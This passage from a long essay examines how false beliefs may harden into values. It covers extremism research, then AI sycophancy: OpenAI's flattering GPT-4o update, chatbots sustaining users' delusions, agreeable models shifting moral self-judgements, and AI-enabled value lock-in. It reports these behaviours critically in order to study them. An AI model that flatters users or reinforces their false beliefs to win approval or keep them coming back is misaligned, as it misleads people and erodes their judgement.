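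Ginges and colleagues changed only the offers, so their experiments do not show whether a sacred value would survive the correction of a false belief behind it. They do show why some corrections might fail. Accurate forecasts may persuade a man who opposes a treaty because he thinks it will ruin the economy, but they are irrelevant to someone who treats the land as sacred, and he may hear them as another bribe.

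A false belief might also help make a value sacred. In 2012 Hammad Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues reported that people who took part in religious rituals more often were more likely to treat political preferences as sacred, especially when they saw their group as under threat. Governments and radio stations can easily exaggerate a threat. But people who already hold something sacred may also be quicker to see threats to it, and the researchers did not test whether correcting people's sense of threat made the preference negotiable again.

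### Social exclusion

A brain-imaging experiment published in 2018 by Clara Pretus and colleagues came closer to showing a value harden. From a survey of more than 500 young men of Moroccan origin in Barcelona, they selected 38 who had said they were willing to support or take part in violence for a jihadist cause. The men played a computer ball-tossing game with players who appeared to be young Spaniards. For half of the men, the other players soon stopped passing them the ball.

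Inside a scanner, the men then rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. Some were sacred to them, while others, such as Islamic teaching in schools, mattered to them but were not sacred. Exclusion made the men treat the non-sacred values more like sacred ones. The excluded men were more willing than the included men to fight and die for the non-sacred values, and a region of the frontal lobe that is more active when people consider sacred values was also more active when the excluded men considered non-sacred ones.

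The cause here was being left out, and nobody gave the men a false account of the world. They wrongly believed that the other players were people, when a computer controlled them, but that one error may not have mattered much. In 2004 Zadro, Williams and Richardson found that people felt hurt by exclusion in the same game even when they knew they were playing against a computer. The exclusion itself seems to account for much of the effect.

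So a correction might not reverse such a change, even if the excluded person had also been misinformed. Telling a man that most Spaniards do not despise Muslims may help if he had overestimated their contempt, but it will help less if employers really do throw away his applications. The study was small, however, and measured only what the men said in the same session, so their answers may have returned to normal by the next day. A propagandist could also create a feeling of exclusion by spreading false stories of hatred, but Pretus and colleagues did not test whether a story would have the same effect as the game.

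### People who leave

The terrorism researcher John Horgan distinguishes disengagement, in which a person stops taking part in violence, from deradicalization, in which they give up the views that supported it. He interviewed about thirty former members of violent groups for *Walking Away from Terrorism* (2009). Nearly all had disengaged, but he thought most had not deradicalized. They had often left because they were tired, afraid, in prison or at odds with their leaders. The views they kept do not show a lasting change in their values, because in many cases nothing had corrected the beliefs behind those views.

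In *Why They Leave* (2017), Mary Beth Altier, Horgan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 87 autobiographical accounts by people involved in terrorism. The writers cited a loss of faith in the ideology as a reason for leaving less often than they cited disillusionment with the group's strategy or actions, quarrels with other members, dull daily tasks or exhaustion. Disillusionment can itself involve correcting false beliefs. A recruit who expected selfless comrades and found petty thieves has learned something true about the movement, even if he still believes everything it taught him about its enemies.

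In *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (2018), David Webber and colleagues more directly measured changes in the views of former Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka until the army defeated them in 2009. The government then detained thousands of them and put most through a rehabilitation programme that included schooling, job training, art and counselling. The researchers followed nearly 500 detainees who received the full programme and about 110 who received a minimal version. After a year, support for violent struggle had fallen more among those in the full programme. This group's feelings of insignificance had also declined, which statistically accounted for part of the difference.

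The researchers also surveyed former members after their release. These people expressed less extreme views than Tamils from similar communities who had never belonged to the group.

Support for violence fell among people who had spent years in an armed movement, and the programme mainly tried to give them work, skills and a sense that they mattered. If that is what changed their minds, many of them had not become permanently committed to violence, and they had supported it not only because of what they believed about the government but also because it met a need that could be met in other ways.

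Detainees and people who feared returning to detention had an obvious motive to tell researchers what the authorities wanted to hear. The researchers did not assign detainees to the programmes at random. The war was over, so someone who still thought the violence had been right could sensibly oppose resuming it. Nobody had measured these people's values before they joined the Tigers, who recruited some members by force and others as children, so some had never chosen the cause and others had no adult values to return to. The study therefore shows that support for violence fell, but not that earlier values came back.

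People who sincerely change their views can keep some of their old reactions. Pete Simi, Kathleen Blee and colleagues interviewed 89 former American white supremacists for *Addicted to Hate* (2017). Many had rejected the movement's ideas and were ashamed of their past, but still had unwanted hostile thoughts and physical reactions. One woman found herself giving a Nazi salute during a quarrel in a restaurant.

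These reactions resemble the belief echoes that Thorson found after a single false accusation, but they had lasted for years. The people who had them thought these reactions were wrong and tried to suppress them, so they are not values in the sense used here. A man who believes in equal treatment but flinches when a black colleague sits down beside him may still treat that colleague worse without deciding to, and he cannot fix this by learning another fact.

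## AI assistants trained to keep their users

People who hold a false belief for years usually have a movement, a forum or a radio station that keeps giving them reasons to believe it. An AI assistant trained to please people could do the same for one person at a time, at any hour and about any belief. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, object that the term implies a motive, which language models lack. They prefer to call the models complacent, so that people look for the cause in developers' decisions.

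### Approval and retention

Developers first train a model to predict text and then to imitate good answers. After that they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Part of the reward often depends on which answers people prefer. Because people cannot compare every answer, developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which ones they would prefer.

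Suppose a user asks whether a colleague's silence proves that he is plotting against her. The assistant could reply that it probably does, or that silence proves very little. If raters choose the first answer in 55% of such cases, the preference model will score agreement slightly higher. A model trained only to maximise that score would agree almost every time, rather than 55% of the time, because agreement always has the higher expected score. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues call this proxy failure in *Technological folie à deux* (2025). Developers want answers that are accurate, fair and good for people in the long run, but they reward a thumbs-up, which is easier to obtain.

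Real training combines several rewards, and some of them favour accuracy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested a preference model designed to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited an assistant to confirm a distorted belief or take over a user's decision, and used the preference model to choose among up to 32 answers to each. This did not much change how often the answers were harmful in these ways. So this preference model neither pushed strongly towards agreement nor protected users from it.

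Retention differs from approval as an objective because approval is how someone rates an answer now, while retention is whether they come back next week. A user may give a thumbs-up to an assistant that praises his hopeless business plan, then cancel his subscription when the business fails. An assistant that finds a mistake in someone's tax return may keep that customer even if the answer gets a thumbs-down. A company can pursue retention without using it as a training reward, for example by testing two versions of a model and releasing the one that people use more. Germani and Spitale distinguish well-meaning developers who reward satisfaction and get agreement as a by-product from developers who deliberately exploit agreement to keep users.

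Even approval depends on the criterion people are asked to use. In an experiment in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people preferred the original models' answers when they chose only by which one they liked. When they also considered which answer would help them discover something about themselves, they chose the retrained models' answers more often, though not in a clear majority of cases.

### What OpenAI and other developers have done

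On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

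None of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released the update. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. By then about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much the ratings alone contributed. The update was also trained for approval rather than retention. Retention may have influenced the decision to release it, because OpenAI also measures how much people use a model in its trials with small groups of users, but the company did not say how much weight it gave this measure.

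*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, August 2025) says that the company does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find the product useful. That is only partly true, because people also return to advisers who flatter them, and a count of visits does not separate these reasons. OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. It also introduced reminders to take a break and said that ChatGPT should help people think through questions such as whether to leave a partner, without deciding for them.

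OpenAI has a financial reason to want users to return. Its *a business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users and describes earning money from advertising and from helping people decide what to buy. This is evidence of an incentive, but it does not show that OpenAI rewards its models for retaining users.

By late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had published principles against sycophancy. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not flatter people or try to maximise their engagement or reliance. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI made honesty and human agency part of the five values that now organise its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. But a company can hold such a principle and still train a model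 that violates it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the faulty GPT-4o update.

Early laws on companion chatbots mostly address other dangers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is not human if users could be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. Legislators dropped an earlier provision against features that encourage excessive engagement. New York has a narrower law with similar rules on disclosure and suicide, and neither law requires an assistant to challenge a false belief.

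### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

Suppose a user describes a false idea to an assistant that agrees with everything. She starts out giving the idea a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. She wrongly thinks the assistant is three times as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one, so she multiplies the odds by three each time it agrees.

| Agreements | Her odds | Her belief | Justified belief |
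|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% | 20% |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% | 20% |
| 3 | 27 to 4 | 87% | 20% |
| 4 | 81 to 4 | 95% | 20% |

After the assistant agrees with her four times, she is about 95% sure of the idea, though she has learned nothing about whether it is true. Her arithmetic is correct, and she need not have wanted the idea to be true. She only overestimates how strongly the assistant's agreement supports it. Even if the assistant always agreed with true ideas and challenged one false idea in ten, four agreements would justify only 28% confidence.

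The error can change a political position very quickly. If the idea is that a minority will cause serious harm, and the user has the same weights as the person in the opening example, she will support restrictions once she thinks the harm is more than 30% likely. A single agreement from the assistant is enough to take her past that threshold. She should return to her old position when she learns that the assistant agrees with everyone, though impressions can persist after a correction.

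*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) develops a fuller version of this argument. In its model, a person sees some evidence, settles on a hypothesis and tells a chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot ignores the hypothesis and supplies examples from the world as it is, so the person gradually approaches the truth. A sycophantic chatbot supplies examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were correct. The person treats these as independent evidence and becomes more confident in the hypothesis, whether or not it is true.

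The average belief of a large group does not change, even though each person becomes certain. Imagine 100 people who each give one explanation a 20% chance and a rival explanation 80%. If they propose explanations in those proportions, 20 will describe the first to the chatbot and 80 the second. After enough tailored examples, those 20 are certain of the first explanation and the other 80 are certain of the second, so the average belief in the first is still 20%.

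Batista and Griffiths tested the model on 557 people with a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, an AI agent based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The table covers four of the five versions of the agent.

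| How the agent chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The agent without special instructions had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. In the conditions that used set rules to choose sequences, every sequence fitted the true rule, so participants could become more confident in a wrong answer without receiving any false information. The Chinese textbooks similarly misled pupils more by selecting what to include than by making false statements.

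Some of the differences are less certain. Discovery rates did not differ significantly between the agents that confirmed and contradicted guesses, and more people dropped out before the final confidence rating when they saw random sequences. Flattery itself may not have been the problem. In the fifth version, the agent enthusiastically praised participants' thinking, and 11.8% found the rule, about twice the share with the ordinary agent. Batista and Griffiths think training on human approval may explain the ordinary agent's behaviour, but the agent may also have interpreted a request for help with a guess as a request to confirm it. Few people care about a rule for three numbers, so the experiment does not show how much an agent's agreement would strengthen a belief about politics or a neighbour.

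### Chat logs from people with delusions

Newspapers and psychiatrists have described people who became delusional during long conversations with chatbots. It is unclear what the chatbots contributed, because people have also built delusions around radio and television, which did not necessarily cause them. Dohnány and colleagues propose that the user and the chatbot strengthen each other's false beliefs, and they found this pattern in 300 simulated conversations. But an AI model played the user as well, so the simulations provide little evidence about people.

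*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) studied real chat logs from 19 people, collected through media contacts and a support group for people who feel that chatbots harmed them. Many of the 19 had come to believe that the chatbot was conscious or that they had made a great scientific discovery. An AI model checked each of the 390,447 messages and labelled about 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion.

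The researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of further ones, and how quickly that influence faded. Users had a much stronger immediate influence on chatbots than chatbots had on users. But the user's influence halved within about half a turn, while the chatbot's took 0.8 of a turn to halve, so after about two turns the chatbot's influence was stronger.

The largest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, its earlier delusional messages nearly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, and raised the odds for the user's next message by about half. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to set off sharp increases in delusional talk and chatbots keep it going. Part of the problem may therefore be a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written. This is different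 from flattering the user, so a developer could remove much of the flattery and still have an assistant that cannot recover from its own mistake.

"Longer-lasting" refers to a few messages, not months or years. The sample consists of people who had severe experiences and chose to share them, so it cannot show how often such conversations happen or how they go for most users. At least ten of the 19 mainly used GPT-4o, the model in OpenAI's withdrawn update. Something outside the conversation, such as a sleepless week, could have affected what a user wrote next. The labels were imperfect and measured what people typed rather than how firmly they believed it. The study did not examine what happened when a chatbot disagreed.

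### Advice about right and wrong

An assistant's agreement can also affect how people judge their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

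The researchers then ran experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been, and about half a point lower on willingness to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. In experiments where participants imagined a conflict and wrote to the other person, about half of the letters admitted fault or apologised after sycophantic advice, compared with three-quarters after critical advice. Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more, and those in the live conversations said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

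The study had no neutral version for comparison. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the critical version was instructed to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The criticism may have made people more apologetic, which could explain part of the gap between the groups. It is also unsurprising that people were less willing to return to a model that had just condemned them. The result on returning is therefore weaker evidence about retention than it seems, and it concerns what people said they would do.

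An adviser's agreement influenced participants more when they thought the adviser was more objective. This fits the Bayesian example well, since it is what we would expect if they took that agreement for independent evidence. Telling them that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

These results don't show that participants valued fairness less. Someone can firmly believe that people who hurt others should apologise, but conclude that he didn't hurt anyone. The sycophantic answers were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so participants may have based their judgments on fewer facts. Asking them afterwards how a stranger should behave in the same situation would have helped show whether they had lowered their standards or judged themselves more leniently.

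### Distorted beliefs and distorted value judgements

Sharma and colleagues looked for this distinction in ordinary use. They used automated tools that kept the text private to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked separately for distorted beliefs, value judgements that conflicted with the user's own values, and actions that conflicted with those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking jobs above nature against her own values, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

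| Type of distortion | Example from the conversations | Share with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Users became convinced that agencies were watching them | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | None | None detected |
| Actions | Users sent messages the assistant had written and regretted it | 0.018% |

Conversations that carried only a risk of distortion were more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of at least one type. Claude sometimes called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" without hearing from the partner. Like Putnam's examples, these words are both descriptions and value judgments.

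The count of zero distorted value judgements is very weak evidence that none occurred. The researchers mostly relied on users expressing regret in the same conversation, and people who have fully adopted a verdict have no regret to express. The study also defined a distorted judgement as one that doesn't match the person's values, so if the values themselves changed, the new judgements would match them and wouldn't count as distorted. The study is therefore about people failing to apply their values, and it could not have detected a lasting change in those values.

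The study provides better evidence about users' approval. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted a false belief. The classifier did find some distorted value judgements in this set, but users rated the conversations containing them well below average, along with those that led to regretted actions. Training on such ratings could therefore reward distortions that users do not notice, even as it discourages the rest.

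### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment on repeated use, the effects of which a single conversation cannot show. The experiment randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging AI, a neutral AI or no AI. Those with an AI discussed a personal problem with it four times a week for three weeks. Over time, the sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding.

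That could help a false belief last, though it is not a change of values. Friends and relatives are often the people who point out that an idea is wrong, and someone who finds them tiring may see less of them.

*LLMs as Oracles* also describes a three-week study in which some participants used a sycophantic AI and others a balanced or challenging one. People in the sycophantic group increasingly asked the AI personal questions with no factual answer, especially about how to interpret themselves and their relationships. The increase was statistically significant only in that group. But a direct comparison found no difference between the three groups' trends (*p* = 0.99), so people may ask any assistant more personal questions as they get used to it.

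### Assistants that argue back

AI models can also weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. Participants then discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to change their minds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later.

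*Just the facts*, a later set of experiments by Costello and colleagues, found that these conversations no longer reduced conspiracy beliefs when the model was not allowed to use facts and evidence. At least some conspiracy beliefs therefore depend on information and respond to a sufficiently detailed correction. A model can address a person's particular reasons for a belief, whereas most of the experiments on immigration gave everyone the same few figures.

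But AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. GPT-4o raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and people rated the version that argued for the conspiracy more favourably. A corrective conversation then reversed the new beliefs, but these were only minutes old, and the experiment did not measure values.

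Average effects may also hide how the people most invested in a theory respond, and they matter most here. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, draw on an analysis of transcripts from the 2024 experiment. These participants often resisted, and some dismissed the chatbot as naive or too trusting of official sources. One complained that it saw everything "as sunshine and rainbows". Wardle and colleagues also criticise the field for relying on short-term changes in survey answers. Two months is longer than most such studies last, but it is a short time compared with the twenty years someone may have held a belief.

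The researchers in these experiments told the model to disagree and paid people to take part, so the results do not show that commercial assistants will correct their users. A customer who dislikes being contradicted can close the conversation or switch to another product, and a company that measures success by how many users return will count that as a failure. The dialogues do show that an assistant can be both accurate and persuasive, so a developer can make it useful without making it agree with users.

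### From retention to values

Retention incentives can change values only through a series of steps, and the evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the later ones.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Rewarding approval makes a model more agreeable | Observed in OpenAI's update, though the company changed several things at once |
| Rewarding retention makes a model more agreeable | Inferred |
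| Agreement makes people more likely to return | Stated intentions, compared with a disapproving model |
| Agreement makes people surer of a false belief | Observed in a number puzzle; chat logs are consistent with it |
| Agreement changes moral judgements | Observed for people's own conduct, immediately afterwards |
| The false belief lasts for years | Inferred |
| The false belief changes values, which stay changed after a correction | Inferred |

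If a user spent years defending a false belief to an assistant that always agreed, the processes described at the start could lead to a lasting change in the user's values. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Epistemic Risks* that feedback loops between people and AI systems could affect what whole societies believe.

An assistant may also have a weaker effect than a movement. People who leave an extremist group can lose their friends, career and marriage, while most people could stop using an assistant without losing any of these. OpenAI also replaced its faulty model within about a day, faster than a government usually rewrites its textbooks. Some users become deeply attached to a chatbot, and this comparison is less reassuring for them.

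A correction test on users would test this directly. Researchers would measure people's beliefs and values, then randomly give some of them a more agreeable assistant and others a more accurate one for a year. They would then give everyone the accurate version and measure again some months later. Deliberately misleading people would be unethical, but companies already test slightly different versions of their assistants on users. They could follow those users for longer and, with their consent, ask about their beliefs and values as well as whether they liked the answers.

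## False beliefs and the long-run lock-in of values

So far, propaganda has influenced people for only a limited time. Foreign armies defeated the Nazis, East Germans brought down their government, and younger generations gradually replaced the people who had grown up under both regimes. This pattern would end under value lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls the future for a very long time and nobody can revise it. If false beliefs had helped form those values, their effects could last for millions of years rather than decades.

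### How AI could make values last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make lock-in technically feasible. They use AGI to mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They think institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

Rulers who want their values to outlive them first have to record those values. A written constitution leaves gaps, which later judges fill with their own views. A stored AGI, or a digital copy of a human mind, could judge situations its makers never imagined. Error correction, which computers already use to repair damaged data, could keep either one unchanged almost indefinitely.

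The rulers also need agents who stay loyal. Human officials have ambitions of their own, and experience changes them. AI systems might also change as they learn, so Finnveden and colleagues describe ways to prevent this. For a difficult decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needs to know about the case. It could also ask many copies and follow the majority. If each copy strayed from the original values on 1% of questions, independently of the others, the majority vote of three copies would stray on about 0.03% of questions, and that of five copies on about 0.001%.

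None of this removes a mistake that was there at the start. If the founders built a false belief about some group into the system, every fresh copy begins with that belief, and the copies all vote the same way. The method preserves false beliefs as effectively as values, unless someone gives the copies better information and they accept it.

Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume it starts with uncontested military and economic power. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumber everyone else and keep copies of anything important in many places. They claim only that all this is feasible. Perhaps few people would want an institution that they could not change if they later changed their minds.

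*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, describes further routes to lock-in. Death has eventually removed every past ruler, but if Stalin could have copied his mind onto computers, he might have filled the whole Politburo with copies of himself. Rulers could also design their successors. MacAskill thinks the citizens of a future dictatorship would be more likely to approve of it than to dissent in secret, because they would have been designed to approve. If they learned the truth, they would have no earlier values to recover.

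A religious zealot might even redesign himself so that no future evidence could shake his faith, and a party loyalist might make his loyalty permanent to prove how deep it is. MacAskill expects that social pressure might push more moderate people to make themselves permanently opposed to whatever their community finds abhorrent.

Nobody would need to achieve all this at once. A government could use ten years in power to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. Ten periods, each twice as long as the last, would add up to 10,230 years. But if the government had a 90% chance of surviving each period, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving all ten, so its chance of survival would have to rise with each period even as the periods got longer.

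### The argument in four premises

These mechanisms would preserve true and false beliefs alike. To conclude that false beliefs could permanently change the values that govern the future, one needs four premises:

1. A group with lasting power has a false picture of the world when it makes durable arrangements.
2. That picture has shaped the group's values as well as its conclusions.
3. The values would not return if the group learned the truth, or the group refuses to learn it.
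4. AI preserves the result.

Someone who gave each of the four premises a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the conclusion a 1 in 16 chance. However, some premises have much more evidence supporting them than others.

Powerful people will probably be wrong about something important, since they always have been. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that locking in today's best guesses risks making errors permanent before anyone can recognise them. Governments and companies may also mislead themselves. Forethought's *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) describes a future in which they flood the public with distracting and misleading material, then train their own AI systems on it. But the essay also describes the possibility that elites keep accurate information to themselves. In that case, the people who make the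 lasting arrangements would know the truth, and false beliefs could matter only through their effects on the people they rule.

The second premise has much weaker support, because no study has followed anyone from a false belief to a changed value. In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, Gooen (2025) expects beliefs to change values more than values change beliefs, but offers this as a hunch, and most panel studies found influence in both directions. But no study has covered a period nearly as long as those considered here. A society that believed a falsehood for three hundred years would raise about ten generations on it, and each would learn its values from people who already believed it.

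The third premise covers two different cases. People may accept the truth and keep their new values, or they may refuse to hear the truth, in which case their values may not have changed. Finnveden and colleagues note that a very cautious institution could ban any reasoning that might change its values, even if the ban halted philosophy. Such a ban could preserve a mistake that the institution's founders would have been glad to correct.

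The last premise depends on engineers learning to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given, which nobody yet knows how to do. Finnveden and colleagues think that humans may lose control altogether if engineers fail at this but keep building more powerful systems, so even without lock-in, people might not remain free to correct their mistakes.

### Preserving values or preserving conclusions

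Even perfectly obedient AIs can differ in what they preserve. Suppose the person from the opening example, whom propaganda persuaded to support restrictions on a minority, founds an AI-run government. The AI later finds strong evidence that the probability of harm, *p*, is only 0.05.

| What the founder told the AI to preserve | How the AI weighs harm against rights | What it does |
|---|---|---|
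| The original weights, 10 for harm and 3 for rights | 0.5 against 3 | Lifts the restrictions |
| The weights after years of propaganda, 10 and 0.4 | 0.5 against 0.4 | Keeps them |
| The original weights and the belief that *p* is 0.6 | 6 against 3 | Keeps them |
| The restrictions themselves | It doesn't | Keeps them |

If the AI preserves the founder's original weights and stays open to evidence, the false belief does damage only until better information undoes the policy. The four premises lead instead to an AI that preserves the eroded weights. Better information can't help in that case, because the AI already knows the truth and is correctly applying the founder's changed values.

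But even an AI with sound values would keep the restrictions for as long as one with eroded values if it had to go on believing that *p* is 0.6, or if it simply enforced the restrictions. The minority would be treated the same either way. Anyone drafting such a constitution should therefore leave factual claims and specific policies open to revision, even if they want to make the values permanent. One example goal that Finnveden and colleagues give is to do whatever a certain group of people would have wanted. This leaves room to correct the group's mistakes, at least if it means what they would have wanted had they known the facts. Another of their examples, revering a particular religion, leaves much less room.

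Some effects of an error would also outlast its correction. MacAskill suggests that settlers might be able to defend star systems so easily that the first owners could keep them forever. If people had excluded some group from the original division because of a false belief about it, the owners might still decline to give that group a share, even if everyone later regretted the exclusion.

### A feedback loop between people and AI

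Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that ordinary use of chatbots could cause lock-in without a government starting it, because language models learn from what people write and people then learn from the models.

In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate a number. Each of them repeatedly takes an honest but imprecise measurement. The people also tell the AI what they currently believe, and the AI combines their beliefs and announces the result to everyone. Each person treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own opinion. They therefore count that opinion twice and report their increased confidence to the AI, and the process repeats.

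Whether this gets out of hand depends on how much they trust one another. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means taking a belief at face value. In one trip around the loop, confidence grows or shrinks by a factor of

number of people × λ₁ × λ₂

With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the factor is 0.81. Each echo is weaker than the last, so new measurements eventually outweigh the echoes and everyone approaches the right answer. With both weights at 0.11, the factor is 1.21. The echo grows exponentially, while the evidence from new measurements grows only linearly. The group becomes certain of an estimate that depends mostly on its earliest measurements, and later evidence barely changes it.

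Qiu and colleagues prove that when the factor is above 1, the group has no chance of settling on the true value. The proof shows that the group stops learning, but not that it ends up far from the truth. The value lies on a continuous scale, so an estimate that is wrong in the fifth decimal place counts as false. Measurements are equally likely to err in either direction, so the early errors of 100 people will partly cancel out. The group would end up far off if the early measurements shared a bias, as they would in a country with one radio station, but the model does not include this. People may also trust an AI less when it speaks for a larger crowd, which would keep the factor down.

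The researchers then simulated the loop in words. They had copies of the model GPT-4.1 nano play 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, for example that population decline will be great for future generations. Another copy played an authority that read all the opinions and summarised them for the group. On a scale from 0 to 1, the opinions gathered near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics, and some agents switched sides. But AI models played every role, none of them saw new evidence, and most of the opinions mixed facts with value judgements, so the simulation could not show a group settling on a clearly false belief.

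To study real people, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with broad subjects near the trunk and specific ideas at the tips. They measured diversity by taking random pairs of concepts and finding the size of the smallest branch that contained both. The score ranges from 0, when the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 0.5 if the smallest branch containing each pair has a thousand concepts.

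The main analysis measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion, which fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the three dates when the service switched to a newer version of a model, the trend turned downwards, as one would expect if each version fed users' earlier opinions back to them, though one of those three results was mixed on other measures of diversity. Among the heaviest 1% of users, new versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant on only two. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early and say they do not know why the drops occurred.

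A fall in diversity also doesn't show that people have come to hold false beliefs. When astronomers persuaded everyone that the Earth goes round the Sun, diversity of opinion fell because people had learned something. A country split between several false ideologies could score very highly on diversity. The measure records which concepts people mention, not what they think of them, so a user who once asked about religion and now asks only about politics may not have changed any opinions. In the theory, lock-in means that views have become hard to change, but nobody tested this by offering these users contrary evidence.

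### Communities that shut out correction

The loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* makes everyone more alike, but other writers expect AI to divide people into groups that can no longer correct one another.

*Risks from AI persuasion*, which the AI researcher Beth Barnes wrote when GPT-3 was new, draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. Barnes observes that ideologies compete, and that those that promote converting others and keeping children in the faith tend to grow. Their growth has been limited because parents pass on their views imperfectly and ideas that fit the facts have some advantage. Persuasive AI could weaken both limits, so the most aggressive ideologies would win more reliably. People would then have reason to fear other groups' AI systems and to keep their children away from them, until each ideological group lived in isolation or one state controlled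 what everybody believed.

Barnes also explained how an assistant could gain trust it doesn't deserve. Its users find it nearly always right about things they can check, such as train times, recipes and local news, so they also believe it about history and politics, where they can't check. She gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would be possible at least a year before AI could plan over long periods, and called her numbers very made-up. She also gave reasons for doubt. Evolution should have made people hard to manipulate, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. She judged the danger to be perhaps a tenth as large as the danger from AI systems with goals of their own.

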